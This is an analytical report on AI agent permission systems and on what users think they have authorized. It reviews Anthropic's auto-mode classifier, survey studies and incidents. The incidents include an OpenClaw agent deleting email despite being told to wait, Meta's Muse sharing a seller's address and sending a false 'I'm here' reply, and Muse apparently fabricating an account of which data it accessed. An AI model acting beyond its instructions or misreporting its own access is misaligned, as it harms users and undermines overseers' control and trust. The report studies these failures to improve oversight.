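People's reasons for interrupting agents support only part of Anthropic's reading. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other people stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These people were clearly paying attention to their work, but few of the listed reasons relate closely to whether the agent had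 exceeded its authority. As with approvals, there is no figure for how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if vigilance stayed the same, because people who have switched prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

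Interrupting an agent works best when the user can undo what it has already done, as a programmer often can by restoring an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its general programming interface were irreversible. But nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be much higher for an assistant that mainly sends email.

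### What the settings mean

Michael and Roesner tested whether agents' settings do what their labels suggest, which Anthropic's usage data can't show. They changed the settings in five commercial agents and gave each agent tasks. Under the "Needs approval" setting, Claude created an email draft without asking for approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. None of the available settings guaranteed that the user would be asked every time.

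The other agents varied widely in how much they involved the user. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a clearly labelled switch for automated review, off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. Claude Cowork's screen suggested that folder access would end with the task, but the permissions persisted in old sessions.

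Two researchers trying a few tasks can show that a label is wrong, since one action taken without asking disproves "Needs approval", but they can't show how often such things happen to users. An earlier survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang (2026), which Michael and Roesner summarize, found similar faults more broadly: coarse permissions, misleading or missing ways to revoke them, and mismatches between what users chose on the screen and what took effect in the system.

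Anthropic's products have changed since the walkthrough. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It is now the built-in starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes manual approval, automatic approval and a mode that skips all approvals, and advises users to closely watch work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Automated review is therefore easier to see and switch off than it was in June.

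"Needs approval" is still hard to understand. In *Claude*, a guide for developers, Hartherz warns that the setting "implies being allowed when using Auto Mode". If so, Ruth could choose "Needs approval" for sending mail, leave auto mode, the new default, on, and never receive a prompt. The meaning of "allow" has changed too. Anthropic says that when Claude first needs a user's connected services in a shared channel, it offers her "Allow", which starts auto mode, or "Allow with review". A user who chooses "Allow" therefore grants permission for the whole task, although the prompt looks like a request to approve one action.

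It is unclear whether users can now withdraw Cowork's folder permissions. Anthropic says "Disconnect" immediately removes Claude's access to a connected service such as Gmail.

Academic designs don't yet offer a ready replacement. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve reduced the user's work, eleven expressed the rules with formal precision, and twelve enforced them without leaving the decision to a model, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial agents did.

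In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 papers with 21 products as of April 2026. Sixteen products let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written policies. No product had users label data as trusted or had a model check each action against the user's request, although 13 of the papers studied these methods. Wang and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment that favoured human participation, and wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

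The spread of auto mode has made that claim outdated. The adoption of permission prompts was weak evidence anyway, because a company can ship them whether or not anyone reads them. Their argument that no model can supply facts missing from the user's request has held up better, and the 132 actions that broke unstated rules are a good example.

### Who sets the reviewer's rules

Anthropic argues that an automated reviewer can make some mistakes and still be an improvement, because it compares the reviewer with what people do now rather than with what a careful reviewer could do. With permission prompts, a programmer has to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work, and many people respond by approving without reading or by turning the prompts off. A classifier doesn't tire, and a mistaken block does little harm because the agent usually finds another way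 to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous.

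The argument is good where the alternative is inattention, and the tester study suggests that it often is. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, as a sign that the classifier is effective. But a count of blocks, like a count of approvals, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

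Michael and Roesner object that automated review gives users little transparency or control, though how much it gives depends on the product. In Claude Code, a user can print the default rules and change which places the classifier trusts, what it blocks, and which exceptions it allows. She can also add prohibitions that no request overrides. She can't change the part that decides what counts as her consent, which is where most of the examined misses occurred. Codex offered only a switch for the session, and the Claude chatbot that Michael and Roesner tested offered no control over the hidden reviewer. In a company, the person watching the agent may not control its permissions, since Anthropic lets administrators set them for everyone who uses a connected service.

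Even a user who has read the rules can't predict the classifier's decisions from them. Under the rules, a vague request to clean up doesn't authorize a mass deletion, but the classifier sometimes treats such a request as consent. If the software enforced a standing rule exactly, Ruth would know something definite about her assistant. Under automated review, she has to assume that the assistant might do anything its permissions allow, because the classifier might let any given action through.

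Fixed prohibitions are more useful to Ruth. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says Claude can't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files in the browser, among other things. If the software always enforces those limits, she can remember and rely on them without knowing anything about the classifier.

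## Interviews and surveys on what people think they have allowed

Researchers have to ask people what they thought they were agreeing to. Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what people believe about an agent, why they allow or refuse things, and what surprises them when they see a list of the permissions they have granted. But the answers don't reliably show what the same people do under time pressure, because the questions make them think about permissions and they may want to seem careful.

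### How people picture an agent

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026). Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the permission questions.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agent behaved, 24.3% partly and 0.9% not at all. Nearly half of the interviewees, however, described their understanding as partial or absent. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". The two groups may have differed, but it is also easier to tick "fully" than to explain an agent to an interviewer.

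The practitioners understood the agent mainly through what it produced. Of them, 73.9% reviewed its changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its logs or reasoning, and 39.1% had another tool or agent check the work. Even so, 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Reviewing output is a sensible way to judge an agent's work but a poor way to learn what a grant covers. Output shows some of what the agent has done, while Yee's R₁ contains everything it could do. If Ruth's assistant has only answered letters, she can't learn from them that it can also delete the choir's calendar.

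*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, which would mislead them whenever the agent departed from the plan. Several also felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One used an agent that another team had set up, and could only guess who had chosen its model.

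Users of agents that operate a screen were also unsure what they had allowed. For *PrivWeb* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 15 users in Chinese, all of whom had university degrees. Many had no clear idea what the agents collected or shared. Some assumed, without evidence, that the agents uploaded their data to the cloud or used it for training. Several participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) didn't understand what "computer use" meant and found it odd that the agent kept asking them to take over and sign in to Google Slides. Signing in gave the agent access to an account, but they experienced it as an interruption.

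### Scope, risk and reversibility

Salerno and colleagues asked the 107 respondents which requests they were more or less likely to allow than others, and which they would never allow.

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow | The agent runs in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to allow | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
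| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow | The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Never allow | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Never allow | Full administrator access | 56.1% |

In these answers, respondents applied two tests, one to the operation and one to the data. Permission to read Ruth's mailbox passes the first because it is read-only, but fails the second because it exposes her email. A consent screen that began with "read-only" might therefore reassure people about a grant that many would refuse if it began with "your email". The respondents were probably thinking of coding agents, which seldom need email access, so the 58.9% doesn't mean most would refuse an assistant like Ruth's.

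Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action. One asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it personally. The same interviewee keeps backups. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse an action, and how. Such a label would help Ruth when an agent asks to archive a message or move an appointment. It could mislead her when the agent asks to read her mail, because reading changes nothing in her mailbox but may be the first step towards a disclosure she can't take back.

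Some practitioners found that they had allowed more than they meant to. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, and it changed other projects too. The agent overreached even though it stayed within its permissions.

People can also misjudge what they have refused. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A person who clicks "deny" may mean "don't run this command" or "don't do anything that needs my password", but the button doesn't distinguish between the two.

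### Stated caution and recorded behaviour

The practitioners could choose more than one description of how they oversee agents. Of them, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits beforehand, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied rarely watched agents in real time, and instead gave them small tasks and relied on reviewing the results. The two findings are compatible, because people who say they interrupt agents may do so rarely.

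Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

At the same time, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command planted among ordinary prompts. The testers were different people working in an artificial setting, so the gap doesn't measure how much the practitioners exaggerated. The practitioners may even have described their own behavior accurately. People can only take extra care over a request they recognize as dangerous, and someone who approves one without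 noticing the danger won't remember a mistake to report in a survey.

Comparing what the same people say and do is more informative. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, had 307 smartphone users decide on hypothetical requests from apps. Some of those with Android phones then reported which permissions they had actually granted. They reported 472 permissions that their phones allowed, and had chosen "allow" in the study for 77% of them. In most of the other cases, they had presumably refused in the study something that an app on their phone could already do. The researchers didn't collect refusals from the phones, so the comparison can't show how often people were stricter in practice than in the study.

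Feeling in control is no better as evidence of protection, since Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

### Predicting what someone would allow

If people answer consistently, a model could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, using the scenario survey that *PrivacySIM* later reused. They recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for tasks such as planning a trip. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

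Several factors were related to people's choices:

- Subject: they chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment items but only 22.2% of financial ones.
- Tool: for travel, they chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.
- Type of data: they withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, even though the task needed it.
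- Personal background: older people chose "always share" less often, while people who were familiar with AI chose it more often.

All but 3.0% of participants shared at least one item that the task did not require. They shared such items about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the items were necessary, compared with about 38% when they correctly recognized them as unnecessary. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a tool could get more data by convincing people that it needs more.

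Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict the answers. It combined a language model with a program that looked for people who had answered similarly. The language model received each person's background, attitudes and earlier answers. The combined model was right 66.9% of the time with no earlier answers, 77.7% with answers to between one and four questions, and 85.1% with all the available history. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests.

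The first figure is less impressive given that 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were "always share", so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no history, the model was still better than such a program at spotting refusals, but even with the full history it would have shared about 15% of the items that people had said never to share.

A more serious problem is that the test used only "always" and "never" answers. Participants had chosen one of the two "ask me next time" options for roughly 55% of the items. The model's accuracy therefore applies only to questions that people had already settled. An assistant that used predictions to decide the others would be ignoring people's explicit request to be asked.

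A predicted choice, however accurate, probably doesn't count as the user's own grant, because a grant is something a person does. If Ruth's neighbour correctly guesses that she would lend him her bicycle, she still hasn't lent it to him. Ruth does make a real grant when she switches the predictor on, because she gives it the power to decide for her. But that grant covers whatever the model will predict, partly from strangers' answers, and no screen could tell her what that is. If she set a standing rule instead, she would also be deciding in advance, but she could say what the rule was.

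Wu's participants answered calmly, after the researchers had asked them about privacy, but a deployed model would learn from real approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of preferences. If Ruth clicked "allow" forty times because she was in a hurry, the model would learn from those approvals as if they were her preferences.

Groschupp and colleagues had each participant write a short statement of their preferences, which a model then used to decide on requests. Its decisions matched the participant's own 70.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the same model without the statement. Some participants' statements contradicted their choices. For example, some statements sounded permissive, but the people who wrote them went on to refuse most requests.

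In 49% of the 611 cases where the model and the person disagreed about whether to allow something, the person agreed with the model after reading its reasons. People changed their minds more often when the model refused something they had allowed (about 60%) than when it allowed something they had refused (27%). Groschupp and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive, but someone who agrees after reading the reasons has still made her own decision.

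Predicted refusals are easier to accept, because they grant no access and Ruth can overrule them. With a very strict threshold for allowing requests, Groschupp's model could decide 64% of them without allowing any that the person had refused. However, 30% of its decisions were refusals of requests the person would have allowed.

### Grants that people forget

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) checked people's memories against their accounts in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*. They first asked 432 Google users what they remembered. Of these, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of apps with access to their accounts.

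In the first survey, 52% of respondents remembered giving an outside app access. The second survey included 95 people who had not remembered doing so or weren't sure, and 52 of them had at least one such app. In the second survey as a whole, 143 people had at least one, with a median of three. The apps had held access for an average of 285 days, and one had held it for nearly seven years.

Balash and colleagues then showed these 143 people up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one at random. A third couldn't remember authorizing at least one of them, and 49% hadn't known that at least one could access data in their account.

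A likely explanation is that many people never took in the grant in the first place. One participant recalled, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." Others assumed that an app must be safe because Google was allowing it. Fading memory is a weaker explanation, because people remembered authorizing 81% of the oldest apps and 74% of the newest, a difference that could be chance. Some forgetting may be hidden, though, because half of the oldest apps were still used every week, which reminded people that they existed.

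Several were surprised that apps they had deleted from their phones still had access, the same mistake Ruth made about her assistant. One hadn't known that the question-and-answer site Quora could see and download their contacts.

After seeing their apps, 43% of participants wanted to remove at least one. The odds that someone wanted to remove an app were about six times as high if they hadn't used it in the past month, and also about six times as high if they didn't find its access beneficial. The number of permissions an app held made no detectable difference. People were thus good at picking out access that no longer served a purpose, but this is a different skill from picking out dangerous access. Of the six most common permissions, the vague "See your personal info" worried them most, ahead of the permission to read, send and permanently delete all their email.

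Of the participants, 95% said the page listing their apps helped them understand which apps and sites had links to their account, and 93% said the same about what the apps could access. About half intended to change a setting, and 71% planned to look again within six months. But the researchers didn't test participants' understanding or check whether they went back. Before the study, 80% of the people with apps had rarely or never reviewed them, and they looked this time because the researchers kept them on the page for a minute. A list like this meets Yee's principle of visibility only for people who open it.

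Reminders might bring more people to the page, and 95% wanted one by email at least once a year. It seems less realistic for apps to seek approval every time they access the account, as 53% wanted, because an app that syncs a calendar could then prompt people all day.

For an AI agent, the page would also have to list standing rules and any permissions stored outside the account. One of Salerno's interviewees wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, and 57.9% of the survey respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

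Expiry is a better remedy for forgotten grants because it works even if the user never visits the page. In Balash's study, 59% of participants were willing to reapprove their apps once a year, and another 29% once a month. Balash and colleagues suggest ending access automatically when someone hasn't used an app recently or the app hasn't contacted Google. The second condition would rarely end an agent's access, because an assistant that checks Ruth's mail every night keeps contacting Google even if she stopped reading its summaries a year ago. One participant asked for the page to show both when they had last used an app and when the app had last used their data. For Ruth's assistant, the countdown to expiry should start from the date she last used it.

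## Incidents in which people misread what they had authorized

The people in Balash's study discovered their forgotten grants when researchers showed them a list, but others find out when something goes wrong. A single well-documented incident can prove that a kind of failure happens and show how. In the first two cases below, people were wrong about who held the grant. In the third, a seller misjudged what a permission covered, and in the fourth, a safety researcher relied on a limit that no software enforced. In the last, a user and a company disagreed about whether there had been a grant at all.

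### An app that called itself "Google Docs"

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an email inviting them to open a shared document, often from someone they knew. The link led to Google's genuine consent screen, where an app called "Google Docs" asked to read, send, delete and manage their email and to manage their contacts. A developer unconnected to Google had made the app and chosen its name. When someone clicked "allow", the app sent the same invitation to that person's contacts.

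Google stopped the campaign within about an hour. It said the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could still mean a million people, and that the app had used contact information but exposed no other data. The permissions that victims granted would also have let the app delete their mail, so the harm was much smaller than it could have been.

The consent screen listed the permissions accurately but misled people about who would receive them. The usual advice to check the web address would not have helped, because the page really was Google's. The request for permission to delete email was a clue, since a word processor has no obvious need to do that. But Robinson and Bonneau found that people guess what a site can do from its name, and the familiar name probably made the list look routine.

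People who had already given the real Google Docs a petname might have recognized the impostor, but only if they noticed that the petname was missing.

Preventing outsiders from using the name requires less of users. The developer Andre DeMarre described this weakness to the group that maintains OAuth in 2011. After the attack, Google tightened its rules on misleading app names and began showing a warning before the consent screens of new, unverified apps. Reserving names protects only those that someone thought to reserve, so anyone could still name an app "Mail Helper".

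### A support tool that exported customer records

In June 2025, Google's threat researchers described a group that phoned employees of companies using Salesforce, a service companies use to keep customer records. The callers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a "connected app", Salesforce's term for an outside program with access to a company's data. The app was a modified version of Salesforce's own tool for exporting records in bulk. It sometimes had a name that fit the caller's story, such as "My Ticket Portal".

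The employees thought they were connecting a support tool, but they were letting the group copy the customer records that the employees could open. Google said that about 20 organizations were affected and that extortion demands sometimes came months after the theft. In August, it disclosed that the group had also copied contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses from one of Google's Salesforce databases. Salesforce said that the attackers had deceived its customers' staff and had not exploited a flaw in its platform.

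A petname would not have helped, because the employee had never dealt with the app before. The caller gave a false introduction and could also have suggested a reassuring petname.

A clearer description of the scope would have had a better chance of alerting people, because "Can copy every customer record you can open" isn't what they would expect of a ticket portal. But the caller could have explained the wording away. The consent-screen experiments didn't test for this, since nobody was on the phone urging participants to click "allow".

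In response to these calls, Salesforce began in September 2025 to block most users from approving connected apps that their company's administrators had not installed. Staff now have to wait for an administrator when they need a new tool. An attacker can still get in by deceiving an administrator, but can no longer choose from all the firm's employees the one most likely to agree.

### What "Allow Always" allowed

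Meta released Muse, a personal agent that acts across a user's apps, in September 2026. Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He wanted to see if it could spare him some bargaining, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026).

Robb entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to a Business Insider report that Arntz (2026) cites in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*. He chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

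Muse did neither. It agreed to a low price, gave a buyer the address and arranged a pickup while Robb was out. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times from a message that Muse sent Robb late that night. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Although these times are Muse's own, they fit the wait of about 20 minutes that the Guardian reported after reviewing messages from the exchange.

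Robb lost a sale and some peace of mind, and the buyer, a stranger, learned where he lived. The two later made amends, but the disclosure cannot be undone.

On 28 September, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, said that in similar reports Meta had investigated, Muse had followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer had arrived. After reviewing the case, Singleton said that Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb, who had gone through the activity with Meta, said he had learned that his permission covered a reply template containing the address.

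Singleton and Robb can both be right. Singleton's finding is about whether Muse stayed within the permission, while Robb's complaint is that he could not tell what the permission included. Robb knew who held the permission and that it was lasting, but he was wrong about what it covered, so it was not legible to him.

It is less clear whether Muse overreached. A seller who enters a pickup address presumably wants some buyer to have it eventually. Robb had expected to approve the buyer first, and the words "Allow Always" were consistent with that. The message saying that he was at home is a separate problem, because permission to send replies covers both true and false ones. Even a perfectly worded prompt would not have prevented it.

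Better wording could well have prevented the rest. A prompt that said "Muse may give your address to any buyer and agree a time to meet" would have described the two consequences Robb didn't expect. Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer. A list of active permissions would have helped less. If it had shown only "Marketplace messages: always allow", he would have misread it the same way.

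Meta already has separate checks for some steps, including making purchases and sending email. It could add one for the first time the account sends out an address. Software can detect this fairly easily when the address is in a template, but recognizing that a conversation has turned into an appointment is harder. A simpler change would be to notify the seller as soon as Muse agrees to a pickup, which would have given him a chance to cancel before anyone set out.

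Afterwards, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. If that instruction was only added to the text the model reads, it had the same weakness as one a Meta safety researcher relied on in February.

### "Confirm before acting"

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. For weeks it did well on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). She then gave it access to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini running the agent and stopped it there.

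The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, which can omit details. Yue's main inbox was much larger than the test one, so it produced far more text.

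The weeks of testing were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. They showed that the agent followed the instruction while it could still read it, but the small inbox may never have triggered the compaction that later removed the instruction. Yue called relying on the tests a "rookie mistake", though most people would see weeks of good behaviour as a reason to trust an agent.

She evidently knew that the agent could delete mail, since she had told it to wait, so she had not misread a consent screen. Her mistake was to treat a sentence in a conversation as a standing rule. Yan cites the case to make this distinction, and adds that a person may intervene too late. Michael and Roesner classify a permission system as the weakest kind when it has no known enforcement and relies on the agent's best efforts to comply. To the user, such an instruction can look much like a rule that software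 enforces. Both may say "ask before deleting", and the difference does not show until the model loses the instruction.

Yue was also wrong about her own powers, and Yee's model treats being right about them as a separate condition for safety. She expected to stop the agent by sending it a message. But a message is only more text for the model, and she needed a control that worked regardless of the model's output. If OpenClaw reached her mail through an OAuth grant, she might have been able to revoke the grant from her phone, but she would have had to remember this while her messages were disappearing.

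Read-only access would have prevented the deletions, whatever the agent forgot. The agent could still have made its suggestions, because the job she had set required only reading. She could then have deleted the messages herself or given the agent separate permission to delete them. This would have been somewhat less convenient, because much of the appeal of such an agent is that it also does the clearing up.

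### A grant that may not have existed

In the same month as Robb's sale, the Inc. columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, denied that Muse had read them without the user's consent.

Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox, to check whether it could read the Messages database. macOS blocked this because the app lacked a permission called Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling another program that might have this permission, and macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would probably have noticed.

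This is good evidence that an ordinary app can't quietly read the database in either of these ways, but it doesn't show what Aten had allowed. Full Disk Access sounds like permission to read files, and someone who grants it for that reason may not realize that it includes their messages. If Aten made that mistake, this is another case of someone misunderstanding how much a permission covered. If not, something happened that Reece's tests did not reproduce.

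Muse's explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications, but Reece concludes that the agent made this up. An overseer who asks an agent what access it has used can therefore get a fluent but false answer. The Mac's privacy settings are a better source because they list the apps that have Full Disk Access. But they show only current permissions, and Aten needed to know which permissions were in force on the day the messages were read. A dated record of each time access was granted or used, kept by the operating system out of the agent's reach, could have settled the dispute.

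### Which remedies would have helped

The table gives a judgement about each of the other four cases. Nobody has rerun them with a different design.

| Case | Petname | Clearer scope | List of active grants | Enforced limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Google Docs" app, 2017 | Perhaps, if users noticed its absence | Unlikely, because the screen already listed the permissions | Only afterwards, to find and remove the app | Yes, if outsiders could not use Google's product names |
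| Salesforce calls, 2025 | No | Perhaps, though the caller could explain it away | Too late to stop the copying | Yes, if only administrators could approve new apps |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | No | No, because Yue knew it could delete | Perhaps, as a faster way to cut it off | Yes, with read-only access |
| Muse and the address, 2026 | No | Probably | Little, unless it showed the address in the template | Yes, if Muse had to ask before sharing an address |

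Enforced limits do best partly because of hindsight, since anyone who knows what went wrong can name a rule that would have stopped it. A harder test is whether somebody would have chosen the rule beforehand. Read-only access passes in Yue's case because it follows from the task she described. Salesforce's rule also passes because an administrator can adopt it without foreseeing any particular call. To set a limit beforehand, Robb would have had to realize that answering buyers and inviting them to his home were separate decisions, and nothing in the prompt gave him reason to.

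The table may also understate how useful petnames are. They work best for telling apart two agents that a person already uses, like Ruth's two assistants called "Mail Helper", and none of these incidents involved that kind of mix-up. Such mix-ups might be rare, or they might seldom make the news. For example, if Ruth sent her letters to the wrong company and the company ignored them, she would have no harm to report.

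### What the reports leave out

Incidents tend to get more publicity when the victim is notable or the harm is visible. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and her job surely helped, since few people expect the head of a safety team to lose control of an agent. Robb publishes for an audience, and his case ended visibly, with a man waiting outside his building. If Muse had given the address to ten buyers who never came, he might still not know.

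One documented case isn't enough to calculate a rate. Arntz cites a report that people downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week, but dividing one by 3 million would count every unnoticed or unreported case as a success. Singleton mentioned "similar reports", so Robb was not the only user to complain, but the statement Constantin quotes doesn't include a number.

Google's figure for 2017 is better because the company could count grants in its own records, but it is a share of all Gmail users, most of whom probably never received the email. We would need to know how many people reached the consent screen and how many of them turned back to judge how convincing the name was.

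Several reports of an incident may also rest on a single account. The coverage of the OpenClaw case goes back to Yue's posts, but descriptions of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database entry says the agent attempted to delete emails, TechBriefly reports that more than 200 were lost, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, says hundreds. Ahmed quotes a speaker at a trade fair in Barcelona who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The accounts agree that the agent ignored an instruction to wait, which is what matters for oversight, but they can't be used to estimate the typical size of the harm. The AI Incident Database's editors created their entry from one news story in June, almost four months after the event. A rise in the number of such entries could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving more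 often, or only that the editors have caught up on earlier incidents.

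## Evidence from built systems that replace the prompt

Matt Robb misread "Allow Always" because he had to infer from two words what Muse would be able to do. A person who grants access by picking the item she wants to share has less to infer. Programmers have built systems that work this way for more than twenty years, first for desktops, then for phones, and recently for AI agents.

### How choosing a file grants access to it

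Suppose Ruth wants to attach the choir's coach contract to an email. On a typical desktop of the early 2000s, her mail program could already open every file she could, whether or not she wanted it to. With a file chooser run by the operating system, the program starts with no access to her files:

1. Ruth clicks "Attach", and the program asks the operating system for a file.
2. The operating system opens the chooser. The chooser can list all her files, but the program can't see the list.
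3. Ruth picks the contract.
4. The operating system gives the program access to the contract and nothing else. If she cancels, the program gets nothing.

Ruth's click identifies the file (designation) and allows the program to open it (authorization). This satisfies Yee's principle of explicit authority.

In *Robust Composition*, Mark Miller presents CapDesk, a desktop built this way to be safe from viruses. Polaris, from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, applied the idea to Windows XP without changing Windows or its programs. It ran each program in a separate account with few permissions. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that the restricted account could access, started Excel there, and kept the copy and the original synchronized. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that file but couldn't read or change the user's other files.

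Polaris also put a petname in the title bar of every restricted program's windows. Without it, a virus in Excel could open a file chooser on top of a Word window, and the user might give a file to the wrong program. Picking a file makes clear what the user is granting, but she still needs a reliable name to know which program will receive it.

At least 25 Hewlett-Packard employees and some outsiders tried Polaris, starting in June 2005. Most hardly noticed it, and one executive used it for several days before the developers mentioned installing it. Viruses ran on a few machines, and the users reported no damage outside the restricted accounts. The pilot is good evidence that office work can continue under such limits, but weak evidence of how much harm they prevent, because the developers were reporting on their own system and had no comparison group. Polaris also didn't restrict network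 access, so a virus could still have sent the open document to a competitor.

### The case against asking again

*Not One Click for Security* (Karp, Stiegler and Close, 2009), whose title states the advocates' position, describes a file-sharing tool whose users never see its authentication, authorization or encryption. When a user shares a file with someone, that ordinary action gives the tool all the information it needs to make the security decisions.

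*The Structure of Authority* (2005) explains why such actions are informative. A program should have only the authority its work requires, but nobody knows how much that is until someone makes a request. A list of permissions written at installation is therefore a guess, while a double-click on a spreadsheet shows exactly which file Excel needs. If the system then asks "May Excel open this file?", the user has to confirm a choice she has just made. Such prompts seem pointless to her and teach her to ignore the next one.

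The argument covers only actions that the user starts, so its strength depends on how many those are.

### How many permissions selection could replace

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to cameras, location, contacts and text messages. An app leaves a space on its page, and the operating system draws a button there. If the user presses the camera button, the app may take a picture. The app can't cover or alter the button. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so the app can't move it under the user's finger just before a press. A fake button is harmless in itself, because pressing it grants no access.

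To estimate how many permissions such buttons could replace, the researchers tried 100 popular Android apps and examined why each one used sensitive resources.

| Reason for access | Share of 143 uses |
| --- | --- |
| The user had just done something that called for it | 62% |
| The app repeated a task on a schedule, such as updating the weather | 8% |
| The app needed permanent access, for example to receive texts | 8% |
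| The access served something else, such as advertising | 8% |
| Unknown | 14% |

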